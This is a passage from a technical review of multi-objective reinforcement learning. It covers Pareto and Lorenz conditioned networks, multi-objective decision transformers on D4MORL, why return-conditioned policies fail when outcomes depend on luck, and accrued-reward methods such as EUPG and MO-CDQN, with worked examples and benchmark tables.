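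Some of the gap comes from the network itself, because a gap exists even in the deterministic version. The rest comes largely from how PCN chooses its targets. In the random version, each stored return comes from a single run, and PCN tends to keep the runs that turned out well. Suppose a policy leads to 30,000 admissions on average, but one lucky run had only 27,000. A user who sees 27,000 on the list and asks for it will get 30,000 on average. When the researchers plotted infections against lost contacts, the front from the random version almost completely dominated the deterministic one, which they attribute to lucky runs.

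The difference in time step between the random and deterministic models may also have contributed. The study's journal version, *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), uses a time step ten times finer in the random model so that its average behaviour matches that of the deterministic one.

Chance has a limited effect here because the model adds up many small random events. If 10,000 people each have a 10 per cent chance of falling ill, about 1,000 will, give or take 30. With 100 people, the number is 10, give or take 3, so the relative error is ten times larger. According to the journal version, randomness matters most when few people are infectious or when a country relaxes a strict lockdown. Chance therefore has the largest effect on targets that require suppressing the epidemic.

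The measured gaps are also between averages. Belgium would go through the epidemic only once, and a policy that hits its target on average can still miss it badly in a single run. A government that judges by ESR would also need to know how much the results vary between runs.

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) trained PCN on a different stochastic simulator, with infections, deaths and economic cost as objectives. One network produced moderate measures when the target return balanced the objectives, strict early measures when it prioritised low infections, and no measures when it prioritised low economic cost. Their simulator scales its noise with the size of each group, so the noise does not average out in a large population as it does in the Belgian model. They drew each front from the undominated runs out of 20, which again favours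 lucky runs.

### Lorenz dominance

PCN has to learn to reach every undominated return, and there can be a great many. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which N yes-or-no decisions lead to 2ᴺ different returns, all on the Pareto front. Ten decisions give 1,024 returns, ranging from (0,1023) to (1023,0).

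If each objective is the benefit to a different group of people, a planner who cares about fairness has no use for most of these. Lorenz dominance, which economists use to compare income distributions, removes many of them. To compare two returns, sort the entries of each from smallest to largest and form running totals. One return Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals Pareto-dominate the other's. For the undominated returns of the two-round game, this gives:

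| Return | Sorted | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| (8,0) or (0,8) | (0,8) | (0,8) |
| (7,3) or (3,7) | (3,7) | (3,10) |
| (6,6) | (6,6) | (6,12) |

The return (6,6) Lorenz-dominates the other four, so only one of the five targets remains. In the example with ten decisions, every return has the same total, and only the two most equal returns, (511,512) and (512,511), remain.

Under Lorenz dominance, moving benefit from a better-off group to a worse-off one always counts as an improvement, as long as the two don't change places. For example, moving 3 units turns (8,0) into (5,3), which raises the running totals, starting from the worse-off group, from (0,8) to (3,8). But Lorenz dominance does not remove every unequal return. The running totals of (8,0) and (3,4) are (0,8) and (3,7), so neither dominates the other, and (8,0) is kept because its total is higher by 1.

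Michailidis and colleagues propose Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), which keep PCN's network but change which episodes stay in the store. LCN ranks each episode by its distance from the nearest Lorenz-undominated return. Two variants measure the distance from a single reference point instead, to reduce the influence of returns like (8,0). LCN-Redist takes the stored return with the highest total and divides that total equally among the objectives, while LCN-Mean averages the Lorenz-undominated returns. With (8,0) and (3,4) in the store, LCN-Redist would use (4,4), which is much closer to (3,4) than to (8,0). No policy has to be able to reach (4,4), because the reference point only decides which episodes to keep.

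All of this assumes that a unit of one objective is worth as much as a unit of any other. The researchers nevertheless used Deep Sea Treasure as a basic check. They describe LCN's hypervolume of 22,838 as on par with PCN's 22,845, but LCN apparently discarded four of the ten treasures in every run. If treasure and time are interchangeable, the nearest treasure Lorenz-dominates the next four, worth 2, 3, 5 and 8. Removing those four from the full front lowers its hypervolume from 22,855 to 22,838, exactly what LCN scored in every run.

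### The λ setting

A planner may want something less strict. Michailidis and colleagues add a setting λ between 0 and 1 and compare returns by

λ × (sorted return) + (1 − λ) × (running totals)

At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares only the sorted returns, so it ignores which group gets which amount but does not otherwise favour equality. Lowering λ can only remove returns from the front.

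In the two-round game, the formula gives (6, 12 − 6λ) for the return (6,6), (3, 10 − 3λ) for (7,3) and (0,8) for (8,0). The return (6,6) dominates all the others up to λ = 2/3, and above that none of the five is dominated. When there are few returns, changing λ can therefore change the set of undominated returns abruptly rather than gradually.

Even λ = 1 can remove solutions from the Pareto front. For example, neither (4,2) nor (1,3) Pareto-dominates the other, but after sorting they become (2,4) and (1,3), and the first dominates the second. A planner who cares which group benefits needs ordinary PCN.

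Two transport lines from the paper that start in the same place show the difference. Their returns for three groups, in ten-thousandths, are (52,61,47) at λ = 0 and (33,63,50) at λ = 1. The first line Lorenz-dominates the second because it has a higher total and gives its worst-off group a higher return. The second is kept at λ = 1 only because its highest entry, 63, exceeds the first line's highest, 61.

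### Transport lines for two to ten groups

In the transport problem, the agent moves from cell to cell across a city map, and its path becomes the new line. The researchers divided the cells into two to ten equal groups by average house price. Each group is an objective, and its reward is the share of that group's travel demand that the latest stretch of line serves. The Xi'an map has 841 cells and a line of 20 steps, while the Amsterdam map has 1,645 cells and a line of 10 steps. The environment is deterministic and γ is 1.

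Michailidis and colleagues compared LCN with PCN and with GPI-LS, the method for linear utilities, giving each method 30,000 training steps and five runs. They measured hypervolume, expected utility and Sen welfare, all rescaled. Expected utility is the average, over many linear weightings, of the best score that the set of policies offers. Sen welfare multiplies a return's total by 1 minus its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all groups receive the same, so (6,6) scores 12 and (8,0) scores 4.

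The results for Xi'an, with PCN's score first and LCN's second, were:

| Groups | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sen welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.83 / 0.54 | 0.94 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.17 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.07 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.46 / 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.00 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.81 |

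LCN's lead on Sen welfare is unsurprising, since its design favours equal returns. Its lead on hypervolume with five or more groups is stronger evidence, because that measure does not reward fairness as such. The researchers attribute the hypervolume lead to the number of targets. PCN ended with fewer than ten policies for two or three groups but more than sixty for ten groups, while LCN stayed below ten throughout. The researchers also report that LCN leads on expected utility above six groups, but PCN scores higher at seven in their results.

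In Amsterdam, LCN again beat PCN on Sen welfare for every number of groups. PCN had higher expected utility up to seven groups, and LCN did from eight onwards. Hypervolume was 0.00 for both from five groups upwards, so it cannot be used to compare them there. A line that misses a group adds no volume if the reference point is zero, and a line of ten steps can easily miss one.

GPI-LS scored at most 0.11 on hypervolume in Xi'an, and the researchers did not test it beyond six groups because of its running time. Its original experiments on larger problems used over 200,000 steps, so the 30,000 used here may have been too few. Still, with four groups in Amsterdam it reached an expected utility of 0.92, against 0.75 for PCN and 0.21 for LCN. LCN-Redist did best with many groups, scoring 0.92 on expected utility with ten groups in both cities.

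### When the target is out of reach

A transport planner sets λ before training, because it affects which episodes the store keeps, and afterwards picks one of the returns that the trained system offers. The agent is then conditioned on a share of demand for each group and a number of steps. Since nothing is random, any return in the store is reachable, and the planner can build the recorded line without running the network again. A target that the planner makes up, such as an equal share for every group, may not be reachable. Michailidis and colleagues do not report how closely the network's lines match their targets.

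In the epidemic problem, the user sets target totals for hospital admissions and lost contacts, and a number of weeks. The targets don't fix the measures for each week, so the agent can respond to bad luck. Suppose the target allows 20,000 admissions and the first five weeks bring 11,000 instead of the expected 8,000. That leaves 9,000 for the remaining weeks instead of 12,000, so the network should choose stricter measures. Reymond and colleagues attribute PCN's good results in the random version of the problem to this kind of correction.

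However, this correction uses up the other total, because stricter measures lead to more lost contacts. At some point, no policy can meet both remaining totals. PCN has no rule for this case, so its output is then a guess based on the nearest examples it has learned. The target also doesn't specify which objective to prioritize, as a utility function would. A government could pick a new target, but if it did so every week without counting the admissions and lost contacts so far, it would be back to stepwise choice.

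## Decision transformers with a target return, and the problem of lucky outcomes

PCN gathers its own episodes, so it can try a target return and measure the return it gets. But designers often have only a fixed set of recorded episodes, because experiments with a real robot or patient are slow or risky. Learning from such recordings is called offline reinforcement learning, and the decision transformer is a widely used return-conditioned method for it. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for agents with a single objective.

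### Predicting the next action

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in modern language models. It reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. A decision transformer reads a sequence of this form:

target, state, action, target, state, action, …

During training, the target at each step is the return the recorded episode earned from that step onwards. In the two-round game, an episode of X then Z becomes "(7,3), round one, X, (3,3), round two, Z". The network learns to predict each recorded action from the items before it. The loss is cross-entropy for discrete actions, as in PCN, and squared error for continuous ones.

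To run the agent, the user supplies the first target. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the target, as in PCN, and adds the result to the sequence. The main difference from PCN is that a decision transformer also takes the recent past as input, usually 20 to 50 steps. Consecutive targets differ by one reward, so the recent rewards can be calculated from the sequence.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on recordings of simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 100 is expert performance. It averaged 74.7 on the three walking robots, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a cautious form of Q-learning for fixed data. It roughly matched CQL on three of four Atari games but scored 15 against CQL's 104 on the fourth, Qbert. They also tried imitating only the highest-scoring part of the data. With plenty of data, this often did about as well as the decision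 transformer. This suggests that setting a high target works much like filtering for the highest-scoring recordings, which is harmless if those recordings show the best decisions.

### Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents

Zhu, Dang and Grover extended return-conditioned policies to several objectives in a workshop paper, *Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents for Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and its full version, *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023). Their agents receive a vector of target returns and a vector of weights for how much the user cares about each objective. Zhu et al. assume that utility is linear in the returns.

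In principle, a vector target already specifies the trade-off. The transformer also receives weights because users are expected to state their preferences as weights, and because the recordings come from many policies with different weights. Zhu and colleagues first supplied the weights as a separate item in the sequence, but they tended to have little effect on the network's output. Attaching them to every state, action and target worked better. Zhu and colleagues also rescale each objective to between 0 and 1 in the data, and multiply each entry of the target by its weight.

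One version, MODT(P), is a decision transformer that sees the last 20 steps. The other, MORvS(P), is a plain network that sees only the current step, and its target is an average reward per remaining step instead of a total. MORvS(P) builds on *RvS* (2021), which divides the future return by the number of steps left in a full-length episode, so an episode that ends early counts as earning nothing for the remaining steps.

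The user supplies weights, so the system has to work out a target return from them. Zhu and colleagues fit a linear model to the recorded episodes to predict each objective's return from the weights. Asking for the highest recorded value on every objective would not work, since no episode achieves all of them together.

A straight line that predicts target returns from the weights can give targets that are not on the front. In the two-round game, linear weights select (8,0) when the weight w on the first objective is above 3/4, (0,8) when it is below 1/4, and (6,6) in between. If the recordings contain these totals for evenly spread weights, the best-fitting lines are 0.5 + 9w for the first objective and 9.5 − 9w for the second. At w = 1/2 the target is (5,5), which (6,6) dominates. At w = 1 it is (9.5,0.5), which no policy can reach. The robots' returns change more gradually with the weights,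 so a line fits them better.

### The D4MORL data and scores

Zhu and colleagues built the D4MORL dataset, with 1.8 million episodes from six simulated environments in the MuJoCo physics engine. Five have two objectives. A cheetah, a swimmer and a walker trade speed against energy, a hopper trades running against jumping, and an ant trades speed in one direction against speed in another. The sixth adds energy saving as a third objective for the hopper.

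The recordings come from policies that an earlier method trained for different weights, with about 70 policies for the ant and 2,445 for the three-objective hopper. For each set of weights, the "expert" data contain the closest policy's actions unchanged. The "amateur" data usually contain distorted versions of those actions, made in most environments by scaling 65 per cent of them by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65. There are 50,000 episodes for each combination of environment, skill level and spread of weights.

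The table shows hypervolume on the expert data with the widest spread of weights. "Imitation" copies the recorded actions given the state and weights, without a target.

| Environment | Recorded policies | MODT(P) | MORvS(P) | Imitation | CQL with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (millions) | 6.32 | 6.21 | 6.41 | 4.88 | 5.76 |
| HalfCheetah (millions) | 5.79 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 5.54 | 5.63 |
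| Hopper (tens of millions) | 2.09 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| Hopper, three objectives (tens of billions) | 3.73 | 3.38 | 3.42 | 2.29 | 0.78 |
| Swimmer (tens of thousands) | 3.25 | 3.15 | 3.24 | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Walker2d (millions) | 5.21 | 4.89 | 5.14 | 3.74 | 3.21 |

Both agents came close to the policies they learned from, and the plain network beat the transformer in all six environments. The state of these robots already describes their position and motion, so a record of the past adds little. On the amateur data, MORvS(P) exceeded the recorded policies for the ant (6.07 against 5.61) but fell short for the three-objective hopper (2.77 against 3.09). The agents trained on amateur data had some advantage, because their targets came from a line fitted to the expert data.

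A target clearly helped, but the table doesn't show that it had to be a vector. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the vector with a single weighted sum on HalfCheetah, MORvS(P) stayed at 5.78 and MODT(P) fell from 5.73 to 5.70. The vector mattered much more when they removed the weights from the input. The transformer then scored 5.59 with the vector and 4.43 without it. This fits the earlier result that fixed linear weights already commit an agent to one policy. D4MORL therefore gives little evidence about targets for users with non-linear utility functions.

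It also provides little evidence about the effects of chance, because the physics is deterministic and each episode starts from almost the same position, with parameters that vary by at most 0.001.

### Newer results on the same data

Researchers still use D4MORL, for example in *FairDICE* (2025), which studies fairness between objectives, but newer methods outperform the original agents. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FP2, a network that gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of states and actions. FP2 learns first from a broad set of recordings and then from those on or near the data's Pareto front. The strongest method it was compared with was MODULI (2024), which also generates behaviour from noise.

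Their comparison removes 30 per cent of the data to leave gaps in the range of weights. These are the hypervolumes for expert data in the "narrow" setting, in the same units as before:

| Environment | MODT(P) | MORvS(P) | MODULI | FP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.05 | 6.06 | 6.18 | 6.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.04 | 5.46 | 5.74 | 5.79 |
| Hopper | 1.85 | 1.98 | 2.07 | 2.10 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 3.18 | 3.32 | 3.15 | 3.81 |
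| Swimmer | 3.03 | 3.10 | 3.16 | 3.26 |
| Walker2d | 4.75 | 4.85 | 5.13 | 5.22 |

FP2 beats MORvS(P) by 3 to 15 per cent. Across all 36 comparisons, its median gain over earlier methods is about 1 per cent in hypervolume and 29 per cent in sparsity, a measure of the gaps between neighbouring solutions. So the recent progress is mostly in covering the front more evenly.

FP2 also drops the fitted line. Following MODULI, it rescales returns based on the weights and then always sets the target return to the maximum, which is 1 on every objective. This target is sensible for a deterministic robot, but in an environment with chance, the agent may not be able to repeat the highest recorded return.

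### A target that only luck can reach

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which always gives a reward of (5,5), and a gamble, which gives (9,9) one time in ten and (0,0) otherwise. The training data come from a policy that chose each action half the time, and the user asks for a return of (9,9).

A return-conditioned policy learns how often each action preceded the requested return. By Bayes' rule, this is

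P(gamble | (9,9)) = P(gamble) × P((9,9) | gamble) / P((9,9))

= (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The policy always gambles. Its average return is 0.1 × (9,9) = (0.9,0.9), which (5,5) dominates. More data or a larger network would not help, because always gambling is optimal under the training objective. The policy would still always gamble if the recorded policy had gambled only one time in a hundred.

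For any state, target and action, the rule is

new probability = recorded probability × P(target | state, action) / P(target | state)

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this rule for a single return, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for vector returns. The rule favours actions that make the target more likely than usual, regardless of what else those actions might lead to.

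Some users would want the gamble under ESR. Someone who needs at least 6 on each objective to get any benefit succeeds one time in ten by gambling and never by playing safe. But under SER, the gamble is worse for any utility function that rises with both objectives. It is also worse under ESR if utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals, since the gamble then has an average utility of 0.9, compared with 5 for playing safe.

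The trained policy correctly takes the safe action whenever the user asks for (5,5). But a user who picks from the undominated recorded returns won't see (5,5) once a gamble has returned (9,9), which dominates it. The chance of this is already 90 per cent after 22 gambles. PCN makes the problem worse by discarding episodes far from the undominated returns. Once lucky gambles filled its store, it would have discarded both the safe episodes and the losing gambles. Lucky runs caused a milder form of this problem in the epidemic study.

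The line fitted by Zhu and colleagues offers some protection against lucky outcomes because it estimates the average return for given weights. If the recorded experts always played safe, the target return would be (5,5). Zhu and colleagues suggest that designers without expert data could fit the line to only the best-performing episodes for each set of weights. When outcomes depend on chance, that selection would let lucky returns influence the target again.

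Even a realistic target can fail. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a choice between a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles, each recorded equally often. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A policy told to earn exactly 1 takes this gamble in a third of episodes, because a third of the episodes that earned 1 did so. Its average is

⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17

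### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target, assuming unlimited data and exact learning. Their theorem covers a single return, with each reward between 0 and 1, and has three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the recorded policy earns the target with probability at least α.
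- **Near-determinism.** Each action has one usual result, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The target at each step equals the reward received plus the target at the next step.

If an episode has H steps, the average shortfall is then at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

PCN's subtraction satisfies the third condition when γ is 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a designer can enforce this condition by adding the accumulated reward to the state, which is the other remedy for stepwise choice.

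In a deterministic environment ε is 0, so the policy reaches any target that the data cover. In a stochastic environment, the ratio of ε to α matters more than ε alone. In the gamble, both objectives always give the same reward, so we can treat them as a single return and rescale it so that 9 becomes 1. Then ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1, and the bound is 2.2. The shortfall can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the gamble succeeded only one time in a thousand, the bound would still be about 2, because the lucky return would become rarer in the data at the same rate. So even in an environment that is 99.9 per cent predictable, the policy can still choose the wrong action if the user asks for the rare return.

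They also show that a better target is sometimes unavailable. Suppose every episode returns either 0 or 1. A good action earns 1 nine times in ten, but the recorded policy chose it only one time in ten. A bad action earns 1 one time in ten, and the recorded policy chose it the rest of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the returns of 1 in the data, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. The only other target is 0, which is worse.

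### Good results that no episode contains

Coverage can fail even in a deterministic problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one where the recorded policy takes the most valuable action only one time in ten. The returns that would identify the better opening then appear with probability at most 10^(−H/2), where H is the number of steps, or at most one episode in ten billion when H is 20. Methods such as Q-learning can compute the value of a long sequence from its parts, so they need only enough data on each individual step to learn its result.

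A related weakness is that return conditioning can't reliably do trajectory stitching, which means joining the good parts of different episodes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central limitation of decision transformers. Suppose one opening action earns (4,4) and ends the episode, while another earns (3,3) and leads to a junction. In every recorded episode that took the second route, the agent then chose an action that earned nothing at the junction. In other episodes, the agent started at the junction and earned (3,3) there. Taking the second route and then the better action at the junction would earn (6,6), but the best recorded episode from the start earned (4,4), so the user asks for (4,4).

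The experiments follow this pattern. On recordings of a simulated ant wandering through mazes, where success requires joining parts of different episodes, Q-learning-style methods did much better than return conditioning. On 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, return conditioning was competitive and the decision transformer did best. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, the Q-learning-style methods did well again.

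Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to fill such gaps with vector targets in *Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer*. Their system recommends a series of items to a user to meet targets for total rating and variety. To widen the data, they rearranged items that each user had already rated into new sequences, some chosen for high ratings, some for variety and some at random. The extra sequences improve coverage but don't separate luck from good decisions. The targets also cover only a moving window of upcoming recommendations, so there is no overall total from which past rewards are subtracted, and the agent doesn't have to make up for a poor start.

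### Conditioning on average results

Paster and colleagues fix the problem with the gamble by changing what the target means. They prove that a policy can reliably reach a target if and only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no extra information about the environment's random results. "The agent chose the gamble" meets this condition because the chance of winning is still one in ten, whereas a return of (9,9) doesn't because it reveals that the agent won. The proof assumes unlimited data, exact learning and a target that occurs in the data.

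Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. A second network tries to predict each next state from the earlier states and actions and the cluster. The first learns to make the clusters useless for this prediction but useful for predicting the agent's actions.
2. A third network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy learns from the recordings, with the cluster averages in place of the actual returns.

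In the gamble, clusters for "won" and "lost" would help the second network predict the result, so the first network doesn't form them. Clusters for "safe" and "gamble" don't help, because the action is already known. The available targets become (5,5) and (0.9,0.9), and a user who picks (5,5), the undominated target, gets the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a decision transformer and CQL on their gambling problem, on Connect Four and on a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes neglects the rightmost column, and some of the data come from a player who always stacks pieces there, hoping the opponent won't block them. The table shows average returns at the best target return, out of a maximum of 1.

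| Problem | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the paper's text, the decision transformer scores at most 0.2 on Connect Four, not 0.80, but ESPER scores higher than either figure. Training on all 5 million steps of data from the game 2048, rather than 5 per cent of them, did not improve the decision transformer, which is what the Bayes calculation would predict. ESPER depends on a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clusters it happens to find.

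These tests all used a single reward. The method could extend to vector rewards, since the third network could estimate an average for each objective. That would suit SER but not ESR, because an average hides how much individual episodes vary. A designer who knows u could instead label each cluster with its average utility, but the user could then no longer choose a trade-off after training.

Pareto Q-learning already uses average vectors as targets. The multi-objective systems of Zhu et al., Yang et al. and Gao et al. instead condition on returns or objective values from recorded episodes, and none of them has a step like ESPER's clustering.

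### Learning from its own episodes

An agent that keeps collecting new data, as PCN does, won't necessarily discover that its lucky targets don't work. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* shows that the error can persist through repeated training, even with unlimited data.

In its example, the agent makes one move and must reach whichever of two places is requested, with each requested half the time. Each action leads to its own place with probability 0.6 and to the other with probability 0.4. The best policy always takes the action for the requested place and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

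Like PCN, the method relabels each episode with the result it achieved. An agent that tried for the first place and landed in the second by accident thereby produces an example of how to reach the second place with the wrong action. The two actions are equally common overall, so the matching action accounts for 60 per cent of the examples for each place. The next policy takes it only 60 per cent of the time, and its success rate is

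0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

This is barely better than the 0.5 of an agent that ignores its goal. The next round of training produces the same proportions, so the policy never improves. If training starts from the best policy, performance falls from 0.60 to 0.52 in one round.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that if the environment is close enough to deterministic, the learned policy reaches its goals almost as often as the best policy would. They assume a finite number of states and actions, exact learning and unlimited data. A standard decision transformer corresponds to a single round of training. When rounds are repeated indefinitely, the proof also requires either a condition on the starting states or a unique best policy. Neither is needed if each new policy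 is mixed with some random choice, which resembles how online versions of the decision transformer train.

This result looks more reassuring than the bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, but it measures success by how often the agent hits its target rather than by its average return. An agent told to get (9,9) that always gambles succeeds 10 per cent of the time. No policy hits this target more often, so the agent is optimal by this standard, even though its average return is dominated.

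### Targets outside the data

If no recorded episode earned the target, both probabilities in the Bayes fraction are zero and the formula is undefined. The agent's behavior then depends on how the network generalizes. Zhu and colleagues found that MORvS(P) followed targets closely within the range of the data, and that in some environments its returns kept rising when they asked for somewhat more. A slightly faster run by a simulated cheetah probably needs only slightly different movements. The gamble has no such continuity, so a target of (7,7) gives the agent no sensible basis for choosing between safe and risky.

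Missing weights cause a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on amateur HalfCheetah data whose weights all lay near the middle of the range. MODT(P) reached a hypervolume of 4.86, compared with 5.69 when trained on widely spread weights, and MORvS(P) reached 4.80, compared with 5.77. Both still beat the recorded policies in the narrower set, which reached 4.21.

Yang and colleagues tested FP2 only on weights they had removed from training. On the ant, it scored 5.70 without further training and 5.83 after 1,000 training steps on data from the missing regions. The same extra training lowered its score on the two-objective hopper from 1.95 to 1.89.

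### Does the agent respond to its inputs?

The standard scores can miss an agent that does the wrong thing for each user. Suppose an agent in the two-round game gets its weights backwards. It gives (0,8) to users who care only about the first objective and (8,0) to those who care only about the second. Its set of returns is the same as a correct agent's, so its hypervolume and sparsity are the same. The usual measure of expected utility also misses the error, because it takes the best return in the set for each user instead of the one the agent delivered.

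de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, propose measuring controllability, meaning how reliably a change in the weights changes behaviour in the intended direction. For each objective, they rank the test runs by weight and by return and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is high if more weight brings more return, near zero if the agent ignores the weights, and negative if it gets them backwards.

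Results from Yang and colleagues show why this is needed. They score alignment by the angle between the agent's return and a reference return for the same weights, both measured from the weight vector. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0.5 when they are at right angles. On the hopper task with gaps in its data, the final FP2 had the highest hypervolume, 2.08, but an alignment of 0.56. An earlier stage of its training had a hypervolume of 2.01 and an alignment of 0.92. Choosing by hypervolume alone would select the version that follows the user's weights less well. De las Heras Molins and colleagues object that angle-based scores, unlike a rank correlation, don't show in which direction the agent errs.

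Their tests are for agents that take weights, but a similar check works for targets. In the gamble, targets of (0,0), (5,5) and (9,9) produce average returns of (0.9,0.9), (5,5) and (0.9,0.9), so the rank correlation is zero. With only the first two targets, it would have been perfect. Rank correlation is not enough for targets, though, because an agent that always delivers half of what the user asks for also gets a perfect score. Measuring the distance between the target and the average result, as Reymond and colleagues did for the epidemic policies, would catch that error.

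## Accrued-reward methods for larger problems and fixed data

Adding the accrued reward to the state can greatly increase the number of states. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and each step gives a whole-number reward from 0 to 4 on every objective. Each objective's total then has 201 possible values, from 0 to 200. Two objectives give 201² = 40,401 possible combinations of totals for every state of the environment, and four give about 1.6 billion. Discounting or fractional rewards can push the number much higher, because fewer sequences of rewards then add up to the same total.

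Under ESR, the agent needs to know only the state, the accrued reward and the time, but a table with an entry for each combination quickly becomes too large. A neural network can avoid the table by giving similar outputs for similar accrued rewards, and a planning algorithm can shrink it by rounding the accrued rewards.

### Policy gradients with accrued reward

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, feed the accrued reward to a network alongside the state and the time. Their method, Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), adapts a standard way of training a policy with a single reward. The standard method runs an episode and then adjusts the network to reduce

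−Σ Rₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Rₜ is the return from step t onwards and π is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. Actions that came before high returns become more likely. With a non-linear u, the value of future rewards depends on past ones, so EUPG uses the utility of the whole return G instead:

−Σ u(G) log π(aₜ | sₜ, c, t)

Here c is the accrued reward at step t. Every action in an episode gets the same weight, u(G), including actions that did not affect the result. The resulting errors average out over many episodes, but they slow learning.

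In one example, an agent has to prepare grilled fish for a feast, and each fish needs two pieces of wood. Each attempt to catch a fish at the river succeeds with probability 0.1. The woods are one step away, and each attempt to gather a piece of wood there succeeds with probability 0.9. With five steps left, an agent at the river with two fish should leave at once, since it has a 66 per cent chance of gathering all four pieces of wood. An agent with no fish should stay for another step or two.

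Roijers and colleagues tested four versions of the method, with or without the accrued reward in the network's input and with or without it in the utility calculation. In the fishing problem, the versions that had it as an input did much better. One of these, which applied u only to future rewards, learned slightly faster than EUPG at first but soon levelled off, and EUPG slowly overtook it. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states and four objectives, however, applying u to the whole return was essential, while adding the accrued reward to the input made little difference to the final result and slowed learning a little.

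### Critics that predict whole distributions

EUPG learns only when an episode ends. An actor-critic method can learn sooner because a second network, the critic, predicts what will follow from the current position. In 2023, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues introduced Multi-Objective Categorical Actor-Critic (MOCAC), whose critic estimates the probability of each possible return vector. Under ESR, a critic that predicted only the average return vector would bring back the errors that affected Q-learning.

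*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to Q-learning. Its agent, MO-CDQN, adds the accrued reward to each possible future return, applies u to each total, and averages the resulting utilities, weighted by probability. In the test problem, one action leads to (3,3) and another leads to (10,0) or (0,10) with equal probability. Utility is the product of the total's two components. The second action has a utility of 0 in every episode, even though applying u to its average return of (5,5) gives 25. A Q-learning method that stores average vectors failed on this problem, while MO-CDQN, MOCAC and EUPG solved it.

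The accrued reward is no longer difficult to handle as an input, but the network's output is a distribution over vectors, and its size grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 50 grid points per objective, the network has to output 2,500 probabilities per action for two objectives and 6.25 million for four. Chouaki and colleagues found that MO-CDQN and MOCAC were competitive with EUPG only when there were few objectives.

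They also compared the methods on Fruit Tree Navigation, where the agent moves down a branching tree and collects the reward at the end of its path. The table shows the best utility each method reached with two objectives.

| Utility function | MO-CDQN | MOCAC | EUPG | MO-CDQN, shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger total | 0.855 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Smaller total | 0.479 | 0.285 | 0.471 | 0.481 |
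| Product | 0.360 | 0.135 | 0.296 | 0.360 |

MOCAC and EUPG had a million steps of experience for each utility function, and MO-CDQN had half a million. In the last column, five learners with different utility functions shared the same half a million steps. Sharing experience partly makes up for a drawback of accrued-reward agents, which normally have to train again for each new u.

These results do not show how well the agents use their memory, though. In Fruit Tree Navigation, all the reward comes on the last step, so the accrued reward is zero whenever the agent makes a choice. The other large test was Deep Sea Treasure, where the accrued reward is only a count of the steps taken so far.

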